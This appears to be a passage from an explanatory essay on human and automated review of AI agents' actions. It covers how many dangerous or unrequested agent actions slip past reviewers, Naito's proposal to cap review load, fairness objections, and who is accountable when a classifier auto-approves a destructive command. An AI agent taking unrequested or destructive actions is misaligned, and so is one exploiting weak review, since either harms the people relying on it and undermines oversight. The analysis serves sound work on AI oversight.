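Naito also objects that people care about the total number of serious failures as well as the rate. If automatic approval lets agents carry out ten times as many actions, and the same share are dangerous, about 11 dangerous actions get through instead of 1.1, which is more than the 8.6 that got through when a person checked the original 1,000.

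People who are saved for rare, high-stakes decisions may still make them badly, because they get less practice at ordinary ones and may know little about what the agent has been doing. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the actions an AI reviewer referred to them still let through almost half of the unrequested ones.

### Limiting how much reaches reviewers

Naito's own proposal is to limit how much work reaches reviewers, without restricting what submissions contain. An institution would estimate how long each submission takes to review by counting features such as its pages, claims and references. It would then cap the total estimated review time of the submissions it admits. People could submit more than their share by waiting longer, with the wait tied to their verified identity. Nobody has to judge a submission's quality before it enters the queue, so this step uses no reviewer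 time and doesn't depend on an AI's judgment.

In simulations using assumed numbers, reviewers fell behind a median of three years later under the proposal than they did with only more reviewers and better tools. Most of that advantage disappeared if the effect of the limits faded within about six years. Naito describes the proposal as a way to gain time.

Naito notes that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The total can still grow if more people submit, so Naito's overall cap would probably be more effective.

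The fairness objection is harder to answer. A system that doesn't take content into account delays an urgent, well-founded court filing as much as a worthless one. Naito acknowledges this, and also that wealthy submitters could pay to get around the limits.

A company that runs its own agents can limit their work more easily. If it cut the 1,000 actions to 500, it would expect five dangerous ones instead of ten, and its reviewer would have a minute for each action instead of 30 seconds. But it would also lose half the useful work. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed at 13.6% despite the extra time, an average of 4.3 dangerous actions would still get through.

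### Who is answerable when nobody looked

People often defend human approval by arguing that someone has to be responsible. If a classifier approves a command that destroys a company's data, neither a court nor an employer can hold the classifier accountable. The user never saw the command, and may never have chosen auto mode, because Anthropic made it the default. The user, the employer and the developer could blame one another.

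But a person's approval doesn't solve this problem if they had no real chance to catch the mistake. Naito cites the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they don't meaningfully control, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who signs off 50 rejected claims in ten seconds is formally responsible for each one, even though the company decided how little time the doctor had.

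Responsibility could instead rest with whoever decides that a type of action doesn't need human review. Before the system goes live, that person or organisation would have to record the decision, the error rate they expect and the evidence for it. They would then have to audit a random sample of the automatically approved actions and pay for any harm those actions cause. This would make automatic approval easier to defend for routine commands, where a company can measure the error rate and undo most mistakes. Automatic approval would be much harder to defend for decisions such as rejecting an insurance claim, where the person affected needs someone who can hear their objection and change the result.
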